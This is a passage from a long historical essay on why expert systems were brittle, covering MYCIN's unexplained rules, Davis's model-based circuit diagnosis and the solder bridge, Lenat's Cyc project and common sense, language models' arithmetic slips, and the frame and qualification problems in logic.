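Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared a group of medical technologists who used a critic for this task with a group who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). This is much stronger statistical evidence than the flight planner's Case 3 provides. Guerlain and colleagues described their study as one of the few to evaluate critiquing.

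However, the comparison was between a critic and no help, so it does not establish that the same technologists would have done worse with a program that simply announced the antibody. The significance level also covers all four cases together, so it does not isolate the cases beyond the critic's own competence, which are the ones that matter for brittleness.

A critic can fail there in two ways. It can miss a mistake, and the user may take its silence for approval. In the blood example, a weak antibody against E might produce no visible reaction with sample 2 although the sample carries E. A critic that knew only the rule for crossing out would not object when the user wrongly crossed out that antibody. A critic can also object to something that is right. If the Flight-Planning Test Bed had commented on finished routes while still treating forecasts as fact, it would have found nothing wrong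 with the eastern route in Case 3 and would probably have objected to the turbulence on the western one. The pilot would at least have formed his own view of the storms before he read the objection. That is the main argument for systems that comment rather than command, and it has indirect support from Case 1, where the pilots who sketched routes looked more closely at the map.

Because pilots who worked alone often missed efficient routes, Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer keep proposing routes but display the best one on each side of a storm, north and south, so that the pilot would have to study the weather to choose between them. They also considered having the computer warn about routes that run close to a developing problem, or withhold those routes altogether. Both would require the program to detect trouble that its forecasts leave out. They cautioned that pilots might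 fixate on the routes the computer offered and overlook a better one.

Thirty years later, designers of cockpit tools were still working on the same problem. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two kinds of AI support for pilots. One recommends a decision in an emergency, which pushes pilots to reason backwards from the recommendation. The other helps them evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight, including when nothing is wrong, and makes no recommendation, to avoid biasing them. The second kind helps only if pilots look at what it displays. The sketching pilots of 1994 could open a map of the winds at any time, but three of them flew into the headwind without doing so.

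## Rules that leave out the reasons behind them

A physician who overrides a standard recommendation usually knows the reason for it and can see that the reason does not apply to the patient. MYCIN's rules recorded what its specialists recommended but not why, so the program could not detect when a recommendation did not apply. In the 1980s several researchers traced the failures of rule-based programs to this omission, and some built programs that reasoned from a causal model, a description of how a body or a machine works.

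William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, met the problem while using MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through GUIDON, a tutoring program he built. When MYCIN asked a question, users could type "why" and the program would print the rule it was trying to apply. That satisfied a physician who wanted to know where the questions were leading, but a student also had to learn why the rule was right. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, showed that MYCIN contained nothing that could explain this.

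### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for any patient under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled writing an essay about this rule a few months after joining the project, because he understood all its words but not why it was correct. The rule did not state the reason, which is that the drug settles in a child's growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, and people do not want that.

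Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that could kill her, and tetracycline is the only drug likely to stop it. Clancey pointed out that the drug won't kill such a patient but the infection might, so a doctor who understands why young children aren't normally given tetracycline can prescribe it anyway and accept the stained teeth. MYCIN could not make that exception because the only condition in its rule against the drug was the patient's age.

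Adding Clancey's chain would not have been enough for the program to break the rule sensibly. The chain ends with "undesirable body change", which covers stained teeth but doesn't indicate how bad they are. The program would also have had to weigh the staining against the danger of leaving the infection untreated. The team could instead have written an exception for life-threatening infections, but, as with the teenage borrower, only if somebody had thought of it first. Logicians ran into the same difficulty.

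Another MYCIN rule with an age limit linked alcoholism to particular bacteria in patients with meningitis. It applied only to patients over 17, on the assumption that younger patients are not alcoholics, so it did not count a 16-year-old's heavy drinking as evidence. The two age limits looked alike in the knowledge base, although one was based on bone growth and the other on a guess about teenagers.

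Clancey also described a real outbreak of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*. People normally caught it by visiting California's San Joaquin Valley, but cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the valley. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organisms to them. Clancey gave these cases as an example of a problem that MYCIN's rules could not diagnose. A physician who understood how people catch the disease could make sense of them, because the disease still worked the same way.

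Leaving the reasons out was reasonable for ordinary patients. Tetracycline affects growing bones in much the same way in every child, so a program that worked through the whole chain of reasons each time would reach the same answer more slowly. The reasons were also hard to collect. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took.

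### Shallow and deep knowledge

Researchers called rules like MYCIN's shallow because such rules link a finding directly to a conclusion. Deep knowledge describes the mechanism that connects the two. In "Artificial Intelligence in Medicine", published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) wrote that rules capture "only the surface behavior of experts". They argued that expertise in difficult cases depends considerably on reasoning about causes, and that most earlier diagnostic programs had failed because they lacked it.

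They illustrated the difference with a patient who has lost blood and is anaemic. A shallow rule that bleeding causes anaemia would attribute the anaemia to the blood loss. A program that also represented amounts might find that the patient had lost a tenth of his blood while his red cell count had fallen by 40%. That loss is too small to explain the anaemia, so the program would look for another source of bleeding or consider a laboratory error.

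Not everyone agreed that a program needs such knowledge while it is running. B. Chandrasekaran and Sanjay Mittal, who built a medical program called MDX, argued in the early 1980s that designers could work out in advance everything that diagnosis requires from the deep knowledge and build it into the program's structure. Their argument is sound for the cases the designers consider, because a rule correctly derived from a mechanism gives the same answer as the mechanism, but faster. The answers differ only when the derivation relied on a false assumption, as when the infection is more dangerous than the drug. By 1987 Chandrasekaran was himself proposing deep models for some kinds of causal reasoning in medicine.

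Clancey noted that an explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue down into the theory of chemical bonds, and that any stopping point is arbitrary. The reason given for a correct rule can also be wrong. Medical students learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that a low glucose level in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists later discredited that explanation, but the sign remained useful. A program that gave the explanation priority over the rule might have discarded a good rule.

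Clancey became less confident that a justification could be objective. In 1993 he wrote that people can find any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change. He thought it more useful to record how the previous version of a program had fallen short in use. He wrote that if he had seen this earlier, he would have challenged medical students in 1975 to defeat MYCIN with new cases from the clinic and explain why it failed.

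### Finding a fault from the circuit diagram

Deep knowledge is easier to write down for digital electronics than for medicine, because engineers draw a diagram of each circuit and can state exactly what every part should do. Randall Davis and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used such descriptions to find faults, a method now called model-based diagnosis. The program predicts what a working device would do, compares that with what the real device does, and looks for parts whose failure would explain the difference.

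Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, worked through a small example that Davis had published in 1984. The circuit has three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier receives a 3 and a 2 and should produce 6. The first adder sums the outputs of the first and second multipliers, and the second adder sums those of the second and third. Both adders should therefore produce 12, but the first produces 10.

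The program traces the wrong output back to the parts that the prediction depended on, which are the first adder and the first two multipliers. It then takes each of these parts in turn, assumes that all the others work, and calculates what that part must have done.

| Suspect | What it must have done | Second output if so | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adder | Added 6 and 6 to get 10 | 12, as measured | Still a suspect |
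| First multiplier | Multiplied 3 by 2 to get 4 | 12, as measured | Still a suspect |
| Second multiplier | Multiplied 3 by 2 to get 4 | 10, but the measurement is 12 | Cleared |

The program rules out the second multiplier because its result also goes to the second adder, which gave the right answer. Measuring the output of the first multiplier then shows which of the other two parts is broken. If the output is 4, it is the multiplier, and if the output is 6, it is the adder.

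The program counts any departure from correct behaviour as a fault, so nobody had to list the ways an adder can break. It can locate a kind of failure that no engineer has seen before, provided the broken part is on the diagram. A rule-based troubleshooter can locate only failures that someone has met or predicted and then written a rule for.

The example assumes that only one part is broken. Without that assumption, the second multiplier could be faulty after all. If it produced 4 and the third multiplier produced 8, the outputs would be 10 and 12, as measured. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) extended the method to several simultaneous faults and used probabilities to choose the most informative next measurement.

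### The solder bridge

The method also assumes that parts affect one another only through the wires on the diagram. A splash of solder that joins two neighbouring pins on a circuit board, which engineers call a bridge, adds a connection that the diagram doesn't show. In *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function*, Davis and colleagues (1982) reported that their own approach could not handle some well-known classes of fault. They blamed an unstated assumption about how circuits fail that they had built into the procedure, and argued that such assumptions should be explicit and that a program should be able to withdraw them.

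Davis (1983), in *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning*, gave the example of a circuit that adds two binary numbers of up to six digits, with separate units for the 1s, 2s, 4s, 8s, 16s and 32s columns. Given 21 + 19, it produced 36 instead of 40. A fault in the unit for the 2s, the unit for the 4s, or the wire carrying the 4s digit of the first number could have caused this error. Davis then tried 1 + 19, and the circuit produced 4 instead of 20. Only a fault in the unit for the 16s or one of its input wires could explain that. Because the two errors had no possible cause in common, no single broken part could account for both.

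Davis had proposed a set order in which to give up assumptions when this happened. The program first assumes that the diagram is correct and that one part has failed. If that leads to a contradiction, it considers bridges, then signals travelling backwards through a part, several faults at once, timing errors, assembly mistakes and finally design mistakes. Davis called this order a plausible guess. Hamscher and Davis describe only two models in the program itself, one of the diagram and one of the board's physical layout, which the program could use to propose bridges.

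In this type of chip, a solder bridge between two wires makes both carry a 0 whenever either should. A bridge can therefore make one wire wrong in one test and the other wrong in the next. To find the bridge, the program searched for pairs of wires that fitted this pattern and then checked whether their pins were neighbours on the board. The first two pairs were too far apart. When it looked inside the units, it found four more pairs, two of which were on neighbouring pins. Davis chose two further sums by hand, 0 + 4 and 4 + 0, and the results identified the bridge.

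A splash of solder joined the wire for the 4s digit of the first number to a wire inside the unit for the 16s. In the first sum, this bridge turned the 4 in 21 into a 0, so the circuit added 17 and 19. In the second sum, the first number had no 4, and the bridge wiped out the 16 instead, so the result was 4 instead of 20. The two points are close together on the board but far apart on the diagram, so reasoning from the diagram alone made one fault look like two unrelated ones.

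The contradiction between the two lists led Davis's program to withdraw one of its assumptions, and MYCIN had no comparable signal. But the contradiction appeared only with the second test. After the first, 21 + 19, the program had three plausible candidates and no sign of trouble with the diagram, so a technician who stopped there might have replaced a working part. A fault outside the model can also happen to produce results that a failure in some working part would explain, and then no contradiction appears.

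### What a causal model costs

Davis described choosing which interactions to include as a dilemma. If the program considers every way one part might affect another, almost any part could be to blame for any fault, but if it leaves out an interaction, it can never diagnose the faults that depend on it. Ten chips with 14 pins each have 140 pins, and so 9,730 pairs that solder could in principle join. Davis kept the number manageable by considering solder bridges only after the simpler explanation had failed, and then only between neighbouring pins. He acknowledged that this was a simplification, since pins elsewhere on a board can bend and touch.

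Some interactions are hard for even engineers to foresee. Hamscher and Davis gave the example of a chip's power supply. Any two components can safely share it, but all of them together may draw enough current to make the voltage fluctuate. They found that most existing programs assumed, among other things, that parts have no memory and that the description of their interactions is complete. Two of the programs they surveyed handled systems of about 2,000 and 10,000 components, largely because signals ran mostly in one direction along relatively few connections.

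A year later, Davis and Hamscher (1988), in *Model-Based Reasoning*, concluded that researchers knew fairly well how to diagnose a device from a model, but not how to model a complex device or choose the right model for a task. The problem remained when de Kleer (2006) returned to bridges. His models allowed the direction of cause and effect to change, but they still had to assume that the circuit had no memory and that a fault in one part could not cause a fault in another. Users can at least check whether these assumptions fit their circuit, whereas MYCIN's age limit for alcoholics came with no stated assumptions to check.

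Doctors have no equivalent of a circuit diagram to reason from. Clancey considered rewriting MYCIN's rules to follow an infection through the body, from the organism's entry to the symptoms, but decided that this was often the wrong way to diagnose. Doctors cannot observe many of the steps, and they often work out how an organism got in only after they have identified it. In meningitis, he wrote, experts mostly rely on weak associations between findings and causes, and use the mechanism to check that a diagnosis fits or to get unstuck. Programs that reasoned from causes needed far more knowledge, as Pople's team found with CADUCEUS, and far more computing. Schwartz and colleagues reported that such programs were too slow to be practical if they examined every case in depth. One remedy was to begin with shallow associations and turn to causes only when those failed to explain the patient's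 findings, much as Davis considered bridges only after a contradiction.

Even so, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that the work on causes had produced new insights but not yet clinically useful programs. They reported no trial comparing a causal program with a rule-based one on the same patients. Davis did not run a rule-based troubleshooter on his adder either, so his work does not measure how much better a causal model copes with unforeseen faults. The bridge was also not really unforeseen. Davis had put bridges second on his list because he already knew that they defeated the simpler method.

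## Missing common sense and the Cyc project

Much of the knowledge MYCIN lacked was simpler than a causal model of a device or organ. It included the facts that patients want to go home, that nobody can be in two places at once, and that people lie about things that embarrass them. John McCarthy argued in 1983 and 1984 that expert systems were brittle because they had none of this common sense. Douglas Lenat agreed, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write such knowledge down by hand. He worked on it until his death in 2023.

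### What McCarthy thought was missing

MYCIN had no terms for doctors, illness or death, and its knowledge did not include the fact that bacteria are living things that multiply and spread between people. A doctor who sees identical symptoms in two members of a family will suspect that one infected the other, but McCarthy noted that users had no way to tell MYCIN that two patients were related.

In the *Common Sense Knowledge* part of his lecture, McCarthy went through six areas of such knowledge and checked MYCIN against most of them. The first was knowledge of how events, especially one's own actions, change a situation. MYCIN made no predictions, so a physician could not ask it what harm penicillin might do to a patient, and the hospital could not ask when the patient would be ready to leave. The second was simultaneous events, the unsolved problem he illustrated with cholera. He also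 listed knowledge of space, which lets a lecturer who sees only a listener's front assume that the listener does not stick out two feet at the back.

The remaining areas concern other people and everyday physics. An advanced MYCIN might have to work out that Dr Smith knows about cholera because he specialises in tropical medicine, or that a patient will refuse a foul-tasting drug unless someone convinces him that he needs it. Everyone knows that a spilled glass of water will break within a fraction of a second and will not splash ten feet. They know this without solving the equations for the flow, which hardly anyone could do, and nobody could do in time to jump out of the way.

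McCarthy did not claim that MYCIN needed all of this. He thought facts about space were probably unimportant to it, and that it managed without planning because its field was so narrow, though he said he might think differently if he knew more about bacterial diseases. Much of the list describes what a robot physician would need. The cholera case is the main evidence that such gaps caused mistakes MYCIN actually made.

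He also doubted that if-then rules could hold common sense. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain a noise or a silence. They can also infer from it that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. An if-then rule ties the fact to one use, so a programmer would have to write it again for each of the others.

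During questions, one listener compared McCarthy's advice to saying that a man who could fly would not have to pay Eastern Airlines. McCarthy answered that he had chosen to talk about problems instead of progress, and that the need for common sense was not a truism, because MYCIN and chess programs did useful work without it. Another listener asked whether a program would need 20 years of experience to acquire common sense, as a person does. McCarthy replied that a program can learn only what it can represent. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned the best values for its numerical settings, but some kinds of good play did not correspond to any setting. He called the existing ways of changing programs "education by brain surgery". A third listener proposed that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy answered that,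 whatever was true of MYCIN, many other kinds of program clearly needed common sense to be useful.

### Falling back on general knowledge

Lenat's version of the argument gave more detail on how common sense would prevent a failure. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote that when people's expert knowledge does not fit a situation, they draw on more and more general knowledge, reluctantly, because it is less powerful. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this the Breadth Hypothesis in 1987. It holds that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations requires the ability to fall back on general knowledge and to draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

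The hypothesis in effect predicts that a system with only specialist rules will fail abruptly outside its field, and that with layers of general knowledge beneath those rules, its answers would gradually weaken but remain sensible.

The analogies were the more speculative half of the proposal. Lenat and colleagues imagined a doctor who has run out of ideas and thinks of the disease as an enemy. Cyc might already match bacteria with soldiers, infection with invasion and drugs with weapons. If it also had a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within, it could propose a medical counterpart and make most of the substitutions itself. They admitted that it was hard to give an example that did not look contrived. Some matches are worthless, such as the one between juries and doughnuts, which both come in twelves. Others work well in one situation but are a "fatal trap" in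 a nearly identical one, as when nuclear weapons are compared with conventional ones. Analogies can therefore be brittle too, and a program that uses them to work outside its field may still fail abruptly, only at a different point.

To gather general knowledge, Lenat's team planned to start from about 400 articles in a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The team wanted to record what the writers had assumed their readers already knew. To understand the first article, a short entry on the fuel coke, a reader has to know that half a piece of coke is still coke, that people burn fuels for the energy stored in them, and that an industry would not turn coal into coke unless the product were worth more than the ingredients. Understanding history required knowledge of people. Given "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened", a reader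 infers that Wellington was alive and had heard the news. Cyc could infer this only if it contained rules about how news of famous people travels and why people pass it on.

The team expected this work to become easier. In the autumn of 1985 an average article still required dozens of new common sense entries, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. Less skilled staff would then copy and edit entries, for example turning the one for pewter into one for another alloy. At one paragraph per person per day, 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, would take about 150 person-years.

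### The interview rule

Lenat and colleagues illustrated the purpose of this knowledge with the interview rule, which fails when a patient lies. A medical expert enters the rule in an ordinary expert system roughly as follows: if the doctor asks the patient in an interview "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has x.

The rule looks sensible to people because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program has only a procedure called AskedInInterview that returns yes, no or unknown, as a laboratory test does. Lenat and colleagues rewrote the rule with meaningless labels that a computer could use equally well: if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C). The rewritten rule contains no sign that B could be lying.

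The usual repair is to add an "unless" condition after each mistake. The rule ends up listing the subjects that patients lie about, such as insanity in the family, illegal drugs and country of birth. The list is never complete, and it changes with what society finds embarrassing.

Cyc would instead question the expert about each term when the rule was first entered. The expert would place AskedInInterview by moving down a hierarchy, from processes to mental processes to communications to querying, and mark it as a kind of querying. He would then indicate that the doctor in the rule belongs to the set of doctors, that the patient belongs to the set of patients, and that x is a symptom. If Cyc had no entry for patients, he could copy the one for students, since both are people who receive a service, and add that the service is medical care and that something is wrong with a typical patient's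 health.

The single link to querying would be enough for Cyc to work out how an interview can fail:

1. Cyc looks for a list of failures in the entry for AskedInInterview and finds none.
2. It looks up how to compute such a list, and finds that it should combine the failures of every step in the activity.
3. It assembles the steps from the more general entries. Querying is a two-way communication, so the doctor conveys a message to the patient and the patient conveys one back. Both also have to remember things.
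4. None of these entries lists failures either, so Cyc looks up how to compute those, and finds that a step fails when one of its requirements does not hold.
5. It collects the requirements of communicating and remembering, and turns each into its negation.

Three requirements, applied in both directions, give six exceptions:

| Requirement | If it fails for the question | If it fails for the reply |
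|---|---|---|
| The listener can understand the speaker | The patient did not understand the question | The doctor misunderstood the reply |
| The speaker wants to convey the message | The doctor did not really want to ask the question | The patient did not want to give the true answer |
| The person remembers accurately | The patient misremembered the answer | The doctor misremembered what the answer meant |

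Cyc could use other general knowledge to discount some of these. Doctors provide a service to patients, so a doctor is unlikely to deliberately mislead a patient with a question. Cyc could also go into more detail and find that the patient might be deaf and the doctor took silence for "I don't know". Lenat and colleagues noted that there is always another level of detail, with increasingly unlikely failures.

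The derivation is impressive because nobody entered a fact about patients who lie. The exception follows from a general statement that people communicate what they want to communicate, which would also give exceptions to rules about police interviews or job applications. But that statement is not enough to determine which answers to doubt, because "The patient did not want to give the true answer" applies equally to a question about a sore throat and one about insanity. To doubt only the second answer, Cyc would also need facts about what embarrasses people, and the team had only begun to enter a tree of human motives, from survival down to curiosity and vengeance.

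Lenat and colleagues suggested that Cyc could look for exceptions to a rule either when the expert enters it or when the expert system gets "stuck" and needs to guess what kind of unusual case it has met. Waiting would not help with the dangerous form of brittleness, because a program that has just accepted a lie is not stuck. Working out the exceptions beforehand avoids that problem, but a rule with six or more exceptions is useless if somebody must rule out every one before the program can apply it. Cyc therefore had to treat its rules as true until there was a reason to doubt them.

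### Defaults, contexts and a million assertions

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that the team had spent about a hundred person-years over the project's first ten years entering about a million general assertions, using about 100,000 basic concepts. One assertion is that a person has to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

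By then the team had abandoned numbers like MYCIN's certainty factors, except where statistics existed. Dozens of people had been making up figures for hundreds of thousands of rules, and the team found that small decimal differences were deciding which rule overrode another. Most assertions in Cyc were now simply true by default. When arguments conflicted, the program compared those for and against, using explicit statements that one assertion was more likely than another.

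Lenat's team also sorted the assertions into contexts, because some are true only under certain conditions. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. During heart surgery you can see the heart, and in total darkness you can't see the nose. Each context holds a set of assertions and the assumptions they share, so nobody has to repeat the assumptions for every assertion. Panton and colleagues describe a context for normal physical conditions, which assumes ordinary temperatures and pressures and includes the statement that fluorine is a gas. Contexts also let Cyc contain both the statement that vampires do not exist and the statement that they have sharp teeth. A knowledge base with millions of assertions will contradict itself somewhere, and Cyc's builders required consistency only within each context.

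This was an improvement on rules whose assumptions nobody had written down, but it protects against brittleness only if the program uses the right context. A program that keeps reasoning in the context for ordinary rooms after the lights have failed will confidently conclude that people can see each other's noses.

McCarthy raised a related difficulty with Lenat and Feigenbaum in 1987. He imagined a program with good descriptions of horses and of children's birthday parties but nothing connecting the two. If someone suggested bringing a horse to a party to give rides, the program would have to work out whether the horse suited the children's ages, what the others should do while one rode, and how to deal with the frightened ones. McCarthy thought that combining separate bodies of knowledge required logic or something equivalent, and he asked how Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed to do it. He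 also guessed that MYCIN would need a new foundation before it could include knowledge of time or living organisms, but that its rules might move to the new foundation more or less intact.

Cyc's first notation listed the properties of one thing at a time, and could not easily express that Austin lies between Dallas and San Antonio, or that one country believes another wants something. Its builders replaced it with an extended form of predicate logic, in which a statement can relate any number of things and can refer to other statements. In one example from 2006, Cyc proved that the Earth cannot run a marathon, because inanimate objects cannot. The same kind of proof would stop a medical program from diagnosing measles in a Chevrolet, if its input identified the patient as a car.

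### Size, cost and customers

Cyc kept growing. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) put it at 15 million rules, and Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* put it at more than 25 million around the time of Lenat's death. The blogger Yuxi Liu put the totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars in *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project.

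Lenat expected a larger knowledge base to grow faster for the same effort, because he believed that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows. By 1995 the team had entered about 10,000 assertions per person-year. Liu's totals work out at 15,000 per person-year over the whole project. That is a gain of about 50%, but Lenat had hoped that from the mid-1990s Cyc would acquire much of its knowledge by reading and learning for itself. The comparison is crude, because the person-years include work on software and the counts may not cover the same things.

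Lenat called the number of assertions in Cyc a red herring. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations and a single rule that any two of them are usually separate unless one is a kind of the other. That rule replaced about a million others, such as the rule that surgeons are rarely masons. Lenat was right that size is a poor measure of competence, but the published record of Cyc consists largely of sizes, with much less on how well it answered questions.

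Lenat reported in 1995 that a working Cyc prototype could search databases for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. The application in the famous example of the 18-year-old borrower contained the same kind of error. Lenat gave no figures for how many such errors the prototype caught or missed, or how often it raised false alarms.

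Cyc later gained commercial customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described work with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" to find candidates for clinical studies. Lucid, which was selling Cyc's services, said the program would explain its choice of patients step by step. The project required new medical knowledge as well as a new interface, so Cyc's general knowledge did not remove the need to add knowledge for each field. The article also named Goldman Sachs as a user. Liu acknowledged that Cycorp had been financially stable for a long time, which is unusual for a small technology company, but argued that all known commercial uses relied on standard methods that firms like Oracle and IBM also sell.

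### Was breadth ever tested?

Outsiders seldom examined Cyc. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, attended a demonstration in 1994 with his own list of everyday questions and published an account of the visit. Cyc did better on the prepared demonstrations than on his questions, most of which it could not yet answer. One afternoon with an unfinished program proves little about its later abilities, but Pratt was right to test it with questions its builders had not seen.

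The Halo pilot used that method on a larger scale. Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, paid three teams, from Cycorp, SRI International and the German firm Ontoprise, to encode about 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus. Each program then sat an exam of new questions and had to justify its answers in English. Noah Friedland and colleagues reported in 2004 that all three did about as well as the median student. The teams later traced many of the failures to the way the engineers had modelled the chemistry.

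Halo is good evidence that programs can answer unseen questions from hand-written knowledge, but poor evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis. Cycorp had by far the largest store of general knowledge, yet its program did not clearly outperform the other two. The exam also kept to the syllabus, so like the trials of MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, it measured performance inside the field of competence. It had no questions just outside that field, where general knowledge should matter most.

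Lenat's team had proposed a suitable test in 1985, which was to connect Cyc to expert systems and other programs and measure how much these improved. They did not say how large the improvement should be, or by when. If there was none, they wrote, Cyc might simply not have passed the "knee of the curve" yet, or the programs might have to be rewritten inside Cyc. They could therefore always attribute a failure to Cyc needing more knowledge. They were stricter about other goals, and said they would rethink the entire project if they could not represent one article of each of the 400 types within a few years.

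Critics focused on the effort Cyc required and its lack of results. David Auerbach, in a passage quoted in Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, gave the example of the rule that cats have four legs. Some cats have lost a leg, so the rule needs exceptions, and such exceptions rapidly increased the programming work. He reported that after more than 25 years Cyc had 5 million assertions and no significant applications, and that Lenat thought it needed 100 million assertions to reason as people do. Liu was later even harsher, finding no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, noting that it never competed on public benchmarks, and saying that Cycorp's secrecy had made matters worse.

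Cycorp answered the point about cats by treating assertions as true by default, so someone can add a three-legged cat as an exception without rewriting the rule. On the scale of the effort, Lenat wrote in 1995 that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success" because they saw no alternative. Panton and colleagues recalled that the original plan was for three ten-year efforts, on the knowledge base, language and automated discovery, each taking two to ten person-centuries. The 2,000 person-years in Liu's estimate fall within that plan, so Cyc stayed within its planned labour but did not achieve what the later stages were meant to bring. Cycorp's reply to the lack of a demonstration was weaker. Panton and colleagues wrote that software tools would remain "idiots savants" until common sense knowledge was fully represented and integrated, which again postpones the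 test until the work is complete.

Stephen Wolfram, whose company sells software built on a large hand-curated store of knowledge, gave a kinder assessment shortly after Lenat's death. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed that an AI must have a great deal of knowledge of the world built in and called Cyc a magnificent experiment, although he had never managed to use it. His praise is compatible with Liu's criticism. Cyc showed that people can write down millions of everyday facts in logic and maintain them for decades, but the published evidence does not settle whether those facts make an expert system less brittle.

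### Common sense learned from text

Lenat chose to enter knowledge by hand because he thought computers could not learn it from text. In 1985 his team wrote that an electronic encyclopedia would be of little use, since AI could extract practically nothing from the raw words. Ten years later he gave examples such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where "they" means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to see this, and Lenat maintained that statistics about which words occur together could not supply that knowledge. Panton and colleagues added that nobody bothers to write down facts like "people who die stay dead".

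Language models have since learned to answer such questions from text alone, without hand-written assertions. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got 87.5% right on WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles much like the one about the demonstrators. Guessing would score 50%, and people score about 94%. Lenat's own sentences would now make a poor test, because they have been in print for decades and may be in a model's training data. But his claim that a machine would need about a million hand-entered axioms before it could begin to learn from text was wrong. People's writing reflects facts they don't state. A model could learn that the dead stay dead, for example, if millions of documents refer to the dead only in the past tense.

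A model can score well on such puzzles and still fail to apply ordinary knowledge when a question takes an unexpected form. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in a 2025 conference paper by adding irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by as much as 65% across the models tested.

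Even a child knows that a small kiwi is still a kiwi, yet the models explained their wrong answers as fluently as their right ones. This is close to what McCarthy meant by brittleness, although the cause cannot be a missing fact, because models answer correctly when asked directly whether small kiwis count. Stronger models have since replaced the 2024 models tested, so the 65% figure doesn't show how current systems perform. The drop also varied widely between models, and the stronger ones tended to lose less.

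According to Digital Watch, Lenat near the end of his life envisaged a hybrid in which a system like Cyc would work with a language model. The combination is attractive because Cyc can show each step of a proof, while a language model covers far more subjects than any team could enter by hand. In 2025 Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues wrote in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource in the spirit of Cyc persists. Two signatories, Michael Witbrock and Blake Shepard, were among the Cycorp authors who retold the story of the Chevrolet in 2006.

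## Unstated assumptions in logic and the frame and qualification problems

A store of everyday facts like Cyc's is of little use unless a program can reason with it. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes how researchers tried to formalise common sense reasoning and soon hit an obstacle. McCarthy, who was also central to this work, explained in *Circumscription* that he had proposed a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in logic and choose an action by proving that it should take it. Such a proof needs two kinds of information that people leave unstated: what an action does not change, and all the conditions that must hold for it to work. The second bears more directly on brittleness, because MYCIN's rules also depended on conditions that nobody had written down.

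### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. They wanted to prove that someone who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it will end up talking to the person at the other end. Their statements did not rule out that the caller had lost his telephone while looking up the number, so to complete the proof they had to add the assumption that he still had it.

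The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a simpler example. Under one rule, painting an object changes its colour, and under another, moving an object changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The two rules are enough to prove that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour. The proof also needs frame axioms, in this case that moving an object doesn't change its colour and painting it doesn't change its position.

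Writing frame axioms is easy with two actions and two facts. With 20 actions and 50 changeable facts, there are 20 × 50 = 1,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, 40 pairs need a statement of what changes and the other 960 need a frame axiom for what stays the same. Each new action can add up to 50 more frame axioms.

MYCIN avoided the frame problem because it never predicted the results of its advice. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy imagined an antibiotic that works only in patients without a fever. To use it on a feverish patient, MYCIN would have had to plan to lower the fever and then check that it had gone. The plan would make sense only if the program could also infer that treating the fever left the infection unchanged. The frame problem therefore matters mainly to programs that plan.

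### A rule with no last exception

The qualification problem is that no one can list every condition an action or rule needs to work as expected. In McCarthy's early example, a traveller crossing a river in a rowing boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can keep adding requirements.

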